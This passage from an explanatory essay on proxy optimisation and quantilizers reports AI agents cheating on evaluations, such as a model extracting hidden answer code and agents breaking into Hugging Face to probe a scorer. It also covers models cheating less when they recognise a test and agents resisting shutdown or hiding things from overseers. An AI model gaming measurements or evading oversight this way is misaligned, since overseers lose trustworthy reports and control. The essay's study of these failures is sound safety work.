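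The main limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of a person. It measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but those labels can themselves differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on that feedback would score the trick highly, and the gold-score curve would keep rising.

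### Curves without a peak

Wahi's September 2026 paper compares optimisation by changing a model's weights, by selecting among its outputs, and by rewriting the instructions it reuses for every task. The paper reports no new experiments on language models, so it can't show which method is most dangerous in practice, but its calculations show why the answer depends on the proxy.

Suppose a different proxy overrates A, the most common output, giving it 0.9 when its true score is 0. With two draws, the average true score falls from 0.31 to 0.18 while the proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Every further draw lowers the true score again, so it is best not to optimise for this proxy at all. Wahi cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found that the true score can do one of four things under selection: keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Someone who assumes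 the true score will rise before it falls, and starts measuring at best-of-16, could miss an immediate decline.

Wahi also modelled prompt rewriting as a restricted method that can tilt the probabilities in only one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The restriction helped with the proxy that overrates the rare outputs. The true score was still 0.60 at the method's limit, whereas best-of-n eventually fell to 0.10. With the proxy that overrates A, the same method ended with a true score of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87, because staying close to the base distribution gives little protection when the overrated output is already common there.

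The same thing can happen with KL divergence as the limit. Wahi describes three equally likely outputs that are all worthless, though one has a proxy score of 1. A policy that moves 0.28 nats away from that output does no harm, while one that moves only 0.013 nats towards it raises its probability from 33% to 40%. KL divergence is a good horizontal axis for plotting one method with one proxy, but it can't be used to rank different methods by risk.

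Prompts add another complication, because people can easily count the words they change but not the resulting change in behaviour, and one added line can alter nearly every answer. In a production system that Wahi had described earlier, an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt and raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Precision in identifying defects, the system's actual task, did not change. This comparison covers two points rather than a full curve, but it was enough to show that the gain was spurious, and it required only a second measure that the prompt hadn't been optimised to satisfy.

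### What happens after a correction

When a curve reveals a fault in the proxy, correcting the fault and continuing to optimise can move the problem elsewhere, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026). Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They did four training runs at each level.

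| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it was more confident in a right answer than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues propose that penalising length discourages hedging, and the model then earns its reward by sounding sure. Shorter answers might also be less accurate for some other reason, such as leaving less room to work towards the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Either way, a developer who checked only length and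 a multiple-choice test would have considered the correction a success, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. One correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward, pooled across all questions, from 0.316 to 0.037. But in a standard test of chat responses, four of the models now favoured shorter answers to the same question, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. In best-of-n selection on mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with one of the corrected models.

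Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can be relied on to detect this kind of failure, even if the true score of every answer is known. Their proof constructs four initial models for which the test data look identical. After optimisation, the correction succeeds with the first model and succeeds with a side effect on another bias with the second. It fails with the other two, moving the pressure to another bias in one and overcorrecting in the other. People can tell these outcomes apart only by examining what the models produce after optimisation, which is why the procedure for drawing a curve calls for new outputs at every step. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers surveyed came with all the necessary evidence. They recommend trying each correction on at least two initial models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency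 to tell users what they want to hear) as well as accuracy.

Optimisation can worsen performance on a good measure even when that measure is part of the objective. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model gave the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens when trained only for correctness, but answered "1" in eight tokens when trained on both rewards. If a response can't earn both rewards, guessing has the higher expected total, because a short guess always earns the reward for brevity, whereas a serious attempt may fail.

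Qwen3-4B, a larger model, solved 22% of problems within four attempts when trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it solved 58%, and its answers were still 44% shorter than with training for correctness alone. Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. The total reward kept rising as correctness collapsed, so anyone who combines several rewards should plot each one separately.

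### Agents that cheat on the measurement

Capable agents can exploit flaws deliberately, as the chess-playing models did, which makes it harder to keep a better measure independent.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

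| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimate differs by a factor of more than twenty depending on how people score the same behaviour, and METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures is closest to what a user wants, but any cheating METR missed would still count as success. The figures come from a single version of the model, so they don't show whether more training made the cheating worse. They do show that a benchmark can't serve as the better measure until somebody has checked how the model got its score.

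Agents may also try to find out how the measurement works. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber-security test. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. One incident can't establish how common this is, but it means designers can't assume a measure is independent just because they left it out of the agent's instructions. If an agent can reach the scorer, or records of how it has scored other agents, it may be able to optimise for the better measure too.

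Even a measure the agent cannot access can mislead if the agent recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers only one added line in one environment. If the effect is real, a curve drawn from tests the model recognises would underestimate how much it cheats in ordinary use.

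Published rates of cheating also depend heavily on the test. For Claude Opus 5.5, peralice's team found a rate of about 30% on its own unfinished benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's results, which Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* dates to 1 December 2026, range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences within one test are probably meaningful, but a low rate is less reassuring when the scenarios are less varied. A peak cannot be located from these figures, because that would require testing the same model at several stages of its training.

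### When the better measure is missing or sees too little

Rare disasters can make the method fail even if the better measure is perfect. In the trading example, one plan in a million causes a crash that does $10 billion of damage. Suppose ordinary profits follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as before, $50,000. Keeping the more profitable of two plans then earns about $28,000 more than picking one at random, a third draw adds about $14,000, and a fourth about $9,000. But each draw also adds almost $10,000 of expected damage, so true utility peaks at three draws.

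A firm would almost certainly miss this. Suppose it tries best-of-1,000 a hundred times and has the head of the trading desk examine every chosen plan. There is a 90% chance that none of them is a crash plan, in which case the plans will look about $160,000 better than random ones, even though the expected loss is nearly $10 million a plan. The firm would have to see enough crash plans to estimate how common they are before it could find the peak by sampling, and that would take millions of draws.

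In other cases nobody has a better measure. The harm might take years to appear, or the agent's work might be too difficult for any available expert to check. People can still ask a second judge, but if it makes the same mistakes as the proxy, both scores will rise together, just as they would if the objective were safe. Testing the system on new questions doesn't solve this, because the judge will make the same mistakes there. A fall in an independent measure is therefore a good reason to stop, but a continued rise is much weaker evidence that further optimisation is safe, because the judge may be missing the harm.

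Some limits on harm don't depend on measuring it. If the proxy's error always stays within a range of width M, Wahi shows that optimisation can change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). This limit is rarely tight enough to be useful. Above 2 nats it exceeds M, which is already the largest change possible. For the trading firm, M is about $10 billion, so even with three draws, or 0.43 nats, the limit is over $4 billion. The firm can get a far tighter limit from how best-of-n works, because three draws can at most triple the probability of any plan, which keeps the expected damage from crashes below $30,000.

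## Choosing at random among the better human-like actions

A quantilizer picks at random among the best-scoring human-like actions. Like keeping the best of three draws, this limits how far the probability of a crash can rise, and designers can choose the limit. MIRI presents quantilization as a precise version of an older, simpler idea, that an agent could stop searching once it finds a plan that is good enough.

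### Accepting anything above a threshold

A satisficer takes any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose the firm asks for a plan that earns at least $100,000, and the human trader's ordinary plans break even on average with a standard deviation of $50,000. About one ordinary plan in 44 qualifies, but so does every crash plan, each of which earns $50 million. The threshold excludes poor plans but doesn't determine which of the rest the agent picks. If the agent runs a powerful search for profit and then checks the result against the threshold, it will return the plan a maximiser would have chosen. It might also hand the job to a maximiser, since maximising is, as MIRI points out, a very effective way to satisfice. Choosing at random among all plans that earn within 1% of the highest profit is no safer, because only crash plans come that close.

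Aspiration-based designs, which Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed in 2024, replace the threshold with a target that the agent should hit in expectation, so overshooting counts as a failure too. A trading agent with a target of $20,000 can't take the $50 million plan every time. But if it otherwise broke even, it could meet the target by choosing a crash plan once in 2,500 times, which would do $4 million of expected damage. Many policies meet the same target, so these designs use separate safety criteria that favour conservative behaviour to choose among them. Protection against the gamble depends on how well the designers choose those criteria.

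A satisficer would be much safer if it went through the human trader's plans in random order and took the first acceptable one, which would make it a quantilizer. It would choose each acceptable plan in proportion to how often the human produces it, and crash plans would make up about one in 23,000 of its choices.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer has a base distribution B, a utility function, and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by expected utility, takes the best-scoring fraction q, and draws from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. The fraction refers to probability under B, so a common action uses up more of it than a rare one does. The probability Q(a) of choosing action a is:

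- B(a)/q, if a ranks above the cut-off
- whatever probability remains, if a is the action at the cut-off
- 0, if a ranks below it

Of Wahi's five outputs from the previous section, E and D have the highest proxy scores, and their base probabilities add up to 0.04. With q = 0.1, the remaining 0.06 comes from the next output, C, which has a base probability of 0.16. Dividing by 0.1 gives E a probability of 5%, D 35% and C 60%, and the agent never returns A or B. When several actions tie at the cut-off, Carey lets the designer order them arbitrarily, whereas the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

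At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the best action the base distribution ever produces.

In practice, designers can approximate a quantilizer by sampling:

1. Choose q.
2. Draw N actions from the human model, where N is well above 1/q.
3. Estimate the expected utility of each.
4. Keep the best qN and discard the rest.
5. Pick one of those at random, with equal chances.

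With q = 0.01 and 10,000 draws, the agent keeps 100 plans and carries out one of them. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small, because the agent has to score at least 1/q plans for each decision. A search would find good plans faster, but designers would need some other way to ensure that the agent's choices still follow the base distribution.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the appeal by comparing the actions to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks an apple at random will very probably get a good one without inspecting any of them.

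### Why hidden costs can rise only so far

The guarantee rests on one inequality. For every action a,

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

This follows from the definition, because actions above the cut-off have probability exactly B(a)/q, the action at the cut-off has at most that, and the others have probability zero. The same cap holds for the sampling procedure with any number of draws N. Action a appears N · B(a) times among the draws on average, and the agent carries out any given draw with probability at most 1/(qN), so the probability that it carries out a is at most the product of the two, B(a)/q.

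Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that the proxy objective leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a) · C(a)

The agent's expected hidden cost is therefore at most the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q, even if nobody knows which actions carry that cost. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the limit is ten times the expected hidden cost of copying the human, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is a hundred times.

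Taylor also proved that no agent with the same limit on hidden cost can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer. An agent must obey the cap to keep its expected hidden cost within 1/q times the human's, whichever actions carry that cost. If it takes some plan 500 times as often as the human does, and that plan carries all of the hidden cost, its expected cost is 500 times the human's. An agent gets the highest expected score under the cap by giving the best action its full allowance of B(a)/q, then the second-best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

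The theorem depends on several conditions:

- An action can be worse than its score suggests but never better.
- All the designers know about the hidden cost is its average under the base distribution.
- They care about the worst case consistent with that knowledge.
- The agent takes only actions that have some probability under the base distribution. Carey proves that giving any probability at all to an action outside it leaves the possible loss unlimited.

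The first condition is the easiest to violate. Carey extends the guarantee to actions that can have a hidden benefit of up to c, but the worst case then gets worse by c(1 − q)/q. Suppose 99 in every 100 of the human trader's plans do other people $1,000 of good, perhaps by making it easier for them to trade, and the hundredth does $99,000 of harm. The human's plans do no harm on average, so copying the human looks harmless. But if the harmful plans are also the most profitable, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them and does $99,000 of harm every time. More generally, MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. That might be quite common, since small decisions can have large consequences, good or bad.

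### The trading agent at different values of q

The human trader's plans have an expected hidden cost of $10,000 each, which is the average damage from crashes. The plans that cause crashes also earn the most, which is the worst case for the cap, because the quantilizer then makes those plans as likely as it can.

| q | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected damage | Profit minus damage |
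|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 300,000 | $58,000 | $33,000 | $25,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $88,000 | $100,000 | −$12,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $138,000 | $1 million | −$862,000 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | $50 million | $10 billion | −$9.95 billion |

At q = 0.01, the expected damage is about seven times the expected profit, even though the chance of a crash is at most one in 10,000. The best value of q is close to 0.3. At q = 0.000001, the cap on the chance of a crash is 1, so the guarantee gives no protection, and the agent crashes the market every time.

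### Best-of-n obeys a cap too

Best-of-n selection is the sampling procedure above with n draws and only one plan kept, so no output can become more than n times as likely as it was. It makes poor use of that limit, though, because only the highest-scoring outputs get near it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) ranks outputs by proxy score and lets u be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of an output at position u by n · uⁿ⁻¹. With 100 draws, the factor is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same limit, but it multiplies the probability of every output in the top 1% by 100 and the rest by zero.

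The two methods have the same worst case, but the quantilizer scores higher. For the trading firm, best-of-3 and a quantilizer with q = 1/3 both limit expected damage to $30,000 a plan, but expected profit is about $42,000 with best-of-3 and $55,000 with the quantilizer.

With best-of-n, generating more candidates also raises the cap. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the resulting error in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base model's own responses. Selecting among N responses can multiply the mean squared error by at most N, so the average error on the chosen response is at most ε√N. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.1 with 100 draws and 1, the whole scale, with 10,000. They also prove that for some problems the loss grows at about this rate.

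Too few draws are also a problem, because the sample may not contain a good response. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best number of draws, the loss from best-of-N can shrink only as fast as ε^(2/3), where ε is the proxy's error, whereas the best possible method has a loss proportional to ε. If someone made the proxy a thousand times more accurate, the loss from best-of-N might therefore fall only a hundredfold. They also found that best-of-N is nearly as good as any method when no response is vastly more probable under the policy the designers would like to match than under the base model.

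Their alternative, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It multiplies the probability of each response by

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is the proxy score, β sets how cautious the agent is, and λ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses below the cut-off get nothing, and the others gain in proportion to how far they exceed it. Because scores have an upper limit, so does the multiplier, at (maximum score − λ)/β. More draws make the sample a better approximation to this distribution without raising the limit. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, whereas accuracy under the pessimistic method did not fall. The designer still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on the proxy's error and on how well the base model covers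 good responses, neither of which anyone may know.

The difference between these methods is visible in Wahi's five outputs when each method moves about the same KL divergence from the base distribution:

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Largest increase in any output's probability | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 1.61 | 5 times | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.045 | 1.63 | 8.8 times | 0.84 | 0.74 |
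| Best-of-16 | 1.68 | 15.4 times | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The proxy scores are almost equal, but the methods with looser caps return the rare, overrated outputs more often. The example favours the quantilizer, because the top fifth of the distribution ends exactly where the good output C does. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer's true score would be 0.69, about the same as best-of-n's peak of 0.68 at eight draws.

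Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-n and look for the right n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to calculate the point at which more selection stops helping. They also apply it to a softer version, which picks among the n draws at random with probabilities that rise with the score. In one experiment they made a proxy that was perfect except on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, which it ranked in reverse. From about 50 draws onwards, the tuned soft version achieved roughly 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. In a second experiment, with small reward models trained on noisy preferences, some proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those the best setting was no selection.

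HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as the number of draws, n, grows. The paper states this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose that, from lowest to highest proxy rank, the first 50% of outputs are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 1, the next 9.9% are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The average true score is then 0.40 with one draw, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with forty and 0.63 with a thousand, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises, which is plausible for a proxy that goes wrong only near the top. But checking this requires true scores for the rarest outputs, and a sample with no crash plans would lead HedgeTune to recommend far too many draws.

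### Choosing q and the base distribution

If k is the highest plausible average hidden cost of actions drawn from the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. Designers can look for the q that maximises this lower bound, or set q to k/L, where L is the largest expected cost they will accept. For example, a firm with a k of $10,000 that will accept an expected cost of $25,000 per plan should set q to 0.4.

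Finding k is hard. If a thousand human plans have led to no crash, the crash rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean an expected cost of $30 million a plan. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about three million plans without a crash. A firm might reach that number by pooling the records of many traders, if their plans are similar enough to those in the base distribution.

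The firm shouldn't set q by adjusting it until profits look good. Demski and Garrabrant warn that raising the risk level will seem to improve performance while the danger grows, possibly until a sudden failure. In the trading table, expected profit rises each time q is reduced, and the firm would probably see no crash until q was tiny. A quantilizer that sets its own threshold as it gains experience would need some protection against the same mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) lists as an open question the conditions under which such an agent is possible.

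A good base distribution makes the choice of q easier. Suppose a fraction p of human plans would succeed at the task and a fraction h would be disastrous. With q set to p, the agent can succeed nearly every time if the proxy ranks plans well, and its chance of disaster is at most h/p. If one plan in a thousand succeeds and one in a million is disastrous, that chance is at most one in a thousand. Designers can lower h/p by modelling careful experts instead of all traders, or by deleting plans known to be harmful. MIRI mentions another option from Taylor's paper, which is to require low impact only in a restricted domain so that the agent can still have a large effect elsewhere.

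The cap is relative to the human model, so if the model makes plans that lead to a crash a hundred times too likely, the permitted chance of a crash is also a hundred times higher. The cap also applies only to a single choice of a complete plan. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the caps for the steps multiply.

### When copying or maximising has the better guarantee

Carey's 2019 paper covers cases where designers know something different about the hidden part of the reward. In each case, the demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k, and the best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed performance.

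If hidden rewards have an upper limit, so that actions can be much worse than they look but not much better, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If they have a lower limit, so that no action's hidden loss can exceed c, either maximising or copying gives the best guarantee. For example, if a plan's hidden costs can't exceed $1 million, an agent that chooses a plan worth $50 million before those costs will gain at least $49 million. An intermediate q gives no better guarantee than the better of the two extremes.

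If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the human has any guarantee. An agent that departs from the human's behaviour must take at least one action more often and another less often. The first action might be terrible and the second wonderful, in amounts that cancel out in the human's behaviour, so the agent's loss can be arbitrarily large. This is an extreme version of the example of the trader whose hidden benefits and harms balanced. It is also arguably the most realistic case for an agent with broad freedom, since its actions could have very large good or bad effects that nobody has accounted for.

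Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, alongside reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy and imitators that copied all the demonstrations. The quantilizers learned by copying only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

| Environment | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | What the maximising agent did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
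|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Keep hopping forwards | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

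The quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three environments, but plain imitation did better than both in two of them. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q it tested. The description of the methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only clear success against imitation was at 0.01, which is outside the range given in the methods.

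These results don't follow the theory closely either. Video Pinball was the only environment where the theory guaranteed anything, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey points out that the agents had only samples from the base distribution, so they could only approximate the quantilizer's choices. The number of samples might explain much of the pattern. The top 1% of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations left 38 to learn from, while the top 1% of Video Pinball's 380 would be about four games. The experiments used only five training runs per setting. They are reasonable evidence that copying good demonstrations is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but weak evidence that quantilizing is worth the trouble when imitation is available.

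### Is a quantilizer a maximiser with a short output?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. If strategies are drawn at random from the base distribution and put in a fixed list, one from the best fraction q will probably appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, so a maximiser can specify it by its position. For q = 0.01, that takes about 6.6 bits plus a few more. Conversely, the critics argue, if the base distribution favours short descriptions, any strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well. Since safety researchers already doubt that restricting an AI's output is enough to control it, the critics conclude that quantilizers fail too.

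The objection is roughly right about the score each agent can reach, but it leaves out how likely each agent is to do harm, which depends on the base distribution. A maximiser that uses 6.6 bits of optimisation to pick the best of 100 randomly drawn human plans has about a one in 10,000 chance of crashing the market. If the bits instead select among short computer programs, a few dozen bits might be enough to specify a program that searches without restriction. A quantilizer over short programs would be just as dangerous, because such a program is not improbable under that base distribution. The objection is therefore a good reason against using a base distribution that favours simple programs, or a very small q with any base distribution. It doesn't undermine the cap for an agent that stays close to human plans.

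### Power and conflict over modest goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers among the agents that tend to seek power. "Retargetable" means that changing the agent's utility function changes what it does. If the base distribution gives equal probability to shutdown and each of the 99 alternatives in the earlier example, a 0.01-quantilizer picks the best state, so it avoids shutdown as often as a maximiser does.

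But a random choice from that base distribution would also avoid shutdown 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent copies people who resist shutdown 10% of the time. The cap then limits a 0.5-quantilizer to resisting at most 20% of the time, so retargeting it to a different utility function can't make it resist reliably. At q = 0.1 the limit rises to 100% and no longer gives any protection. How readily a quantilizer seeks power therefore depends on q and on how often the humans it copies seek power.

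A related objection is that even modest goals can cause conflict. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still find that the surest way to get them is to stop people from shutting it down. This is a strong argument against satisficers and against capping the objective, because removing the people who could interfere is acceptable by either standard. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose such plans as long as they are rare in the base distribution. If one human plan in a billion involves disabling the overseers, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in ten million times.

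The defence is much weaker against milder forms of the same behaviour, which are common among people. If 2% of the human trader's plans hide something from the risk manager, and hiding it is profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 might hide something in every plan. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour includes ordinary dishonesty, and the cap lets the agent be dishonest up to 1/q times as often.

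A quantilizer could also get round the restriction by building another agent. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor. These points can both be true, depending on whom the quantilizer copies. Traders seldom write powerful optimisers, so a quantilizer that copies them will seldom do so either, but writing one might be quite ordinary for a quantilizer that copies machine-learning engineers.

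### Whether the loss of performance is too great

Google DeepMind researchers judged in 2025 that quantilization reduces performance too much to be a practical safeguard. The trading example supports this view. At its best setting, the firm's agent earns an expected $58,000 per plan, and the human trader beats that amount about one time in eight. A developer whose competitors optimise without such a limit would have a strong incentive to lower q, and the first few reductions would seem successful.

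But the size of the loss varies a lot with the task. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chemist's proposals for a new material would work and one in a billion would be dangerous. With q = 0.0001, an agent with an accurate proxy could suggest a working material nearly every time, and the chance of a dangerous proposal would be at most one in 100,000. Quantilization loses little on tasks like this one, where people occasionally succeed and hardly ever cause a disaster.

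The objection is hardest to answer for tasks beyond human ability. If human plans succeed less than once in a billion attempts, the agent can succeed reliably only if q is below one in a billion. The guarantee then puts no limit on the probability of any disaster that human plans cause once in a billion times.

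## Applying the limit to long sequences of actions

Most agents make many choices in a row. If designers apply a quantilizer's cap to each step separately, an agent can carry out a plan that no human would, even though each step is ordinary.

### How the cap compounds

Suppose the trading agent makes one trade an hour for 20 hours, and 20 heavy sales in a row crash the market. Each hour, a human trader would make a heavy sale half the time, regardless of what happened earlier. The human would therefore crash the market in about one in a million 20-hour runs, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Suppose also that heavy sales are the more profitable half of each hour's trades. An agent that quantilizes each trade with q = 0.5 then always makes a heavy sale. It crashes the market every time, even though it makes no individual trade more than twice as often as the human would.

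With a cap of 1/q on each of T steps, a sequence can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as under the base distribution. At q = 0.1, the factor for 20 steps is 10²⁰. Keeping the factor at 100 requires a q of about 0.79, since 0.79²⁰ is roughly 1/100. The agent then discards only the worst fifth of the possible trades each hour. Its chance of making a heavy sale rises from 50% to 63%, and its chance of a crash is about one in 10,000.

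A 0.01-quantilizer that picks a complete 20-hour plan has the same chance of a crash but earns more. The table assumes that hourly profits are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the whole plan's profit has a standard deviation of $50,000, as before.

| Where the limit applies | Largest permitted increase in a plan's probability | Chance of a crash | Expected profit, leaving crashes aside |
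|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, q = 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | $133,000 |
| Each trade, q = 0.79 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | $80,000 |
| Each trade, q = 0.5 | 1 million times | Certain | $178,000 |
| Each trade, q = 0.1 | 10²⁰ times | Certain | $392,000 |

The gap between the first two rows widens as the number of steps grows. If the same plan consisted of 1,000 smaller trades, q would have to be 0.995 for each trade, and expected profit would fall to about $21,000, while the whole-plan quantilizer would still earn $133,000. Designers also divide tasks into steps fairly arbitrarily, so a value of q that is safe for hourly decisions may be useless for decisions made every minute.

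A better human model can reduce the problem, because a real trader who had sold heavily for ten hours would probably start to worry. If the human model takes the earlier trades into account and gives an eleventh heavy sale a 1% chance, a 0.5-quantilizer will make that sale at most 2% of the time. But this doesn't help when a harmful plan is made up entirely of slightly unusual steps, because there is no point at which people would stop.

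### Limiting whole policies or single steps

The most direct solution is to quantilize over complete policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Carey does this for multi-step tasks, scoring each policy by its total reward over an episode. The one-step guarantee still holds, because choosing a policy is a single choice. But the designers need a base distribution over complete policies, and the agent has to estimate how well each policy would do before it acts. For a task that takes months, there may be very few human examples to learn from.

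Copying the highest-scoring episodes, as Carey's experimental agents did, differs slightly from quantilizing over policies, because some of those episodes scored highly through luck. Suppose a trader opens a risky position on half of all days. The price then rises nine times out of ten, which puts the day among the best. When the price falls, the trader doubles the position half the time, and doubling also puts the day among the best. The best days make up 47.5% of the total, so a quantilizer over policies with q set to 47.5% could make no sequence of events more than 2.1 times as common. An agent that copies the trader's actions from the best days always opens the position and always doubles it after a fall. It therefore doubles a losing position on 10% of days, four times as often as the human, who does so on 2.5%.

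Quantilizing over whole policies can also be far too cautious. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A calculation shows one way this can happen. If an agent makes 1,000 unrelated bets and draws from the best 10% of complete sequences, its average result per bet improves by only 0.055 standard deviations. If it instead draws from the best 10% of options for each bet separately, the average improves by 1.75 standard deviations.

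The separate limit is safe if the hidden cost of each bet doesn't depend on the other bets. The agent's expected hidden cost on each bet is at most ten times the human's, so its expected total is too. Taylor studied this case as a series of independent games whose rewards and costs add up. Broker's fees fit the assumption fairly well, but a crash that takes 20 heavy sales to trigger does not.

Designers can therefore group together the steps over which harm could build up, and apply the limit to each group as a single choice. If nothing the agent does today affects tomorrow's risks, a limit on each day's plan is enough. Otherwise, even with q = 0.01 for each day, a scheme that takes ten days can become 100¹⁰ times as likely. The limit need not be the same at every step. An agent making 20 decisions could use q = 0.1 for the two most important and copy the human for the other 18, which keeps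 the total factor at 100.

### Limiting how often the agent reaches each state

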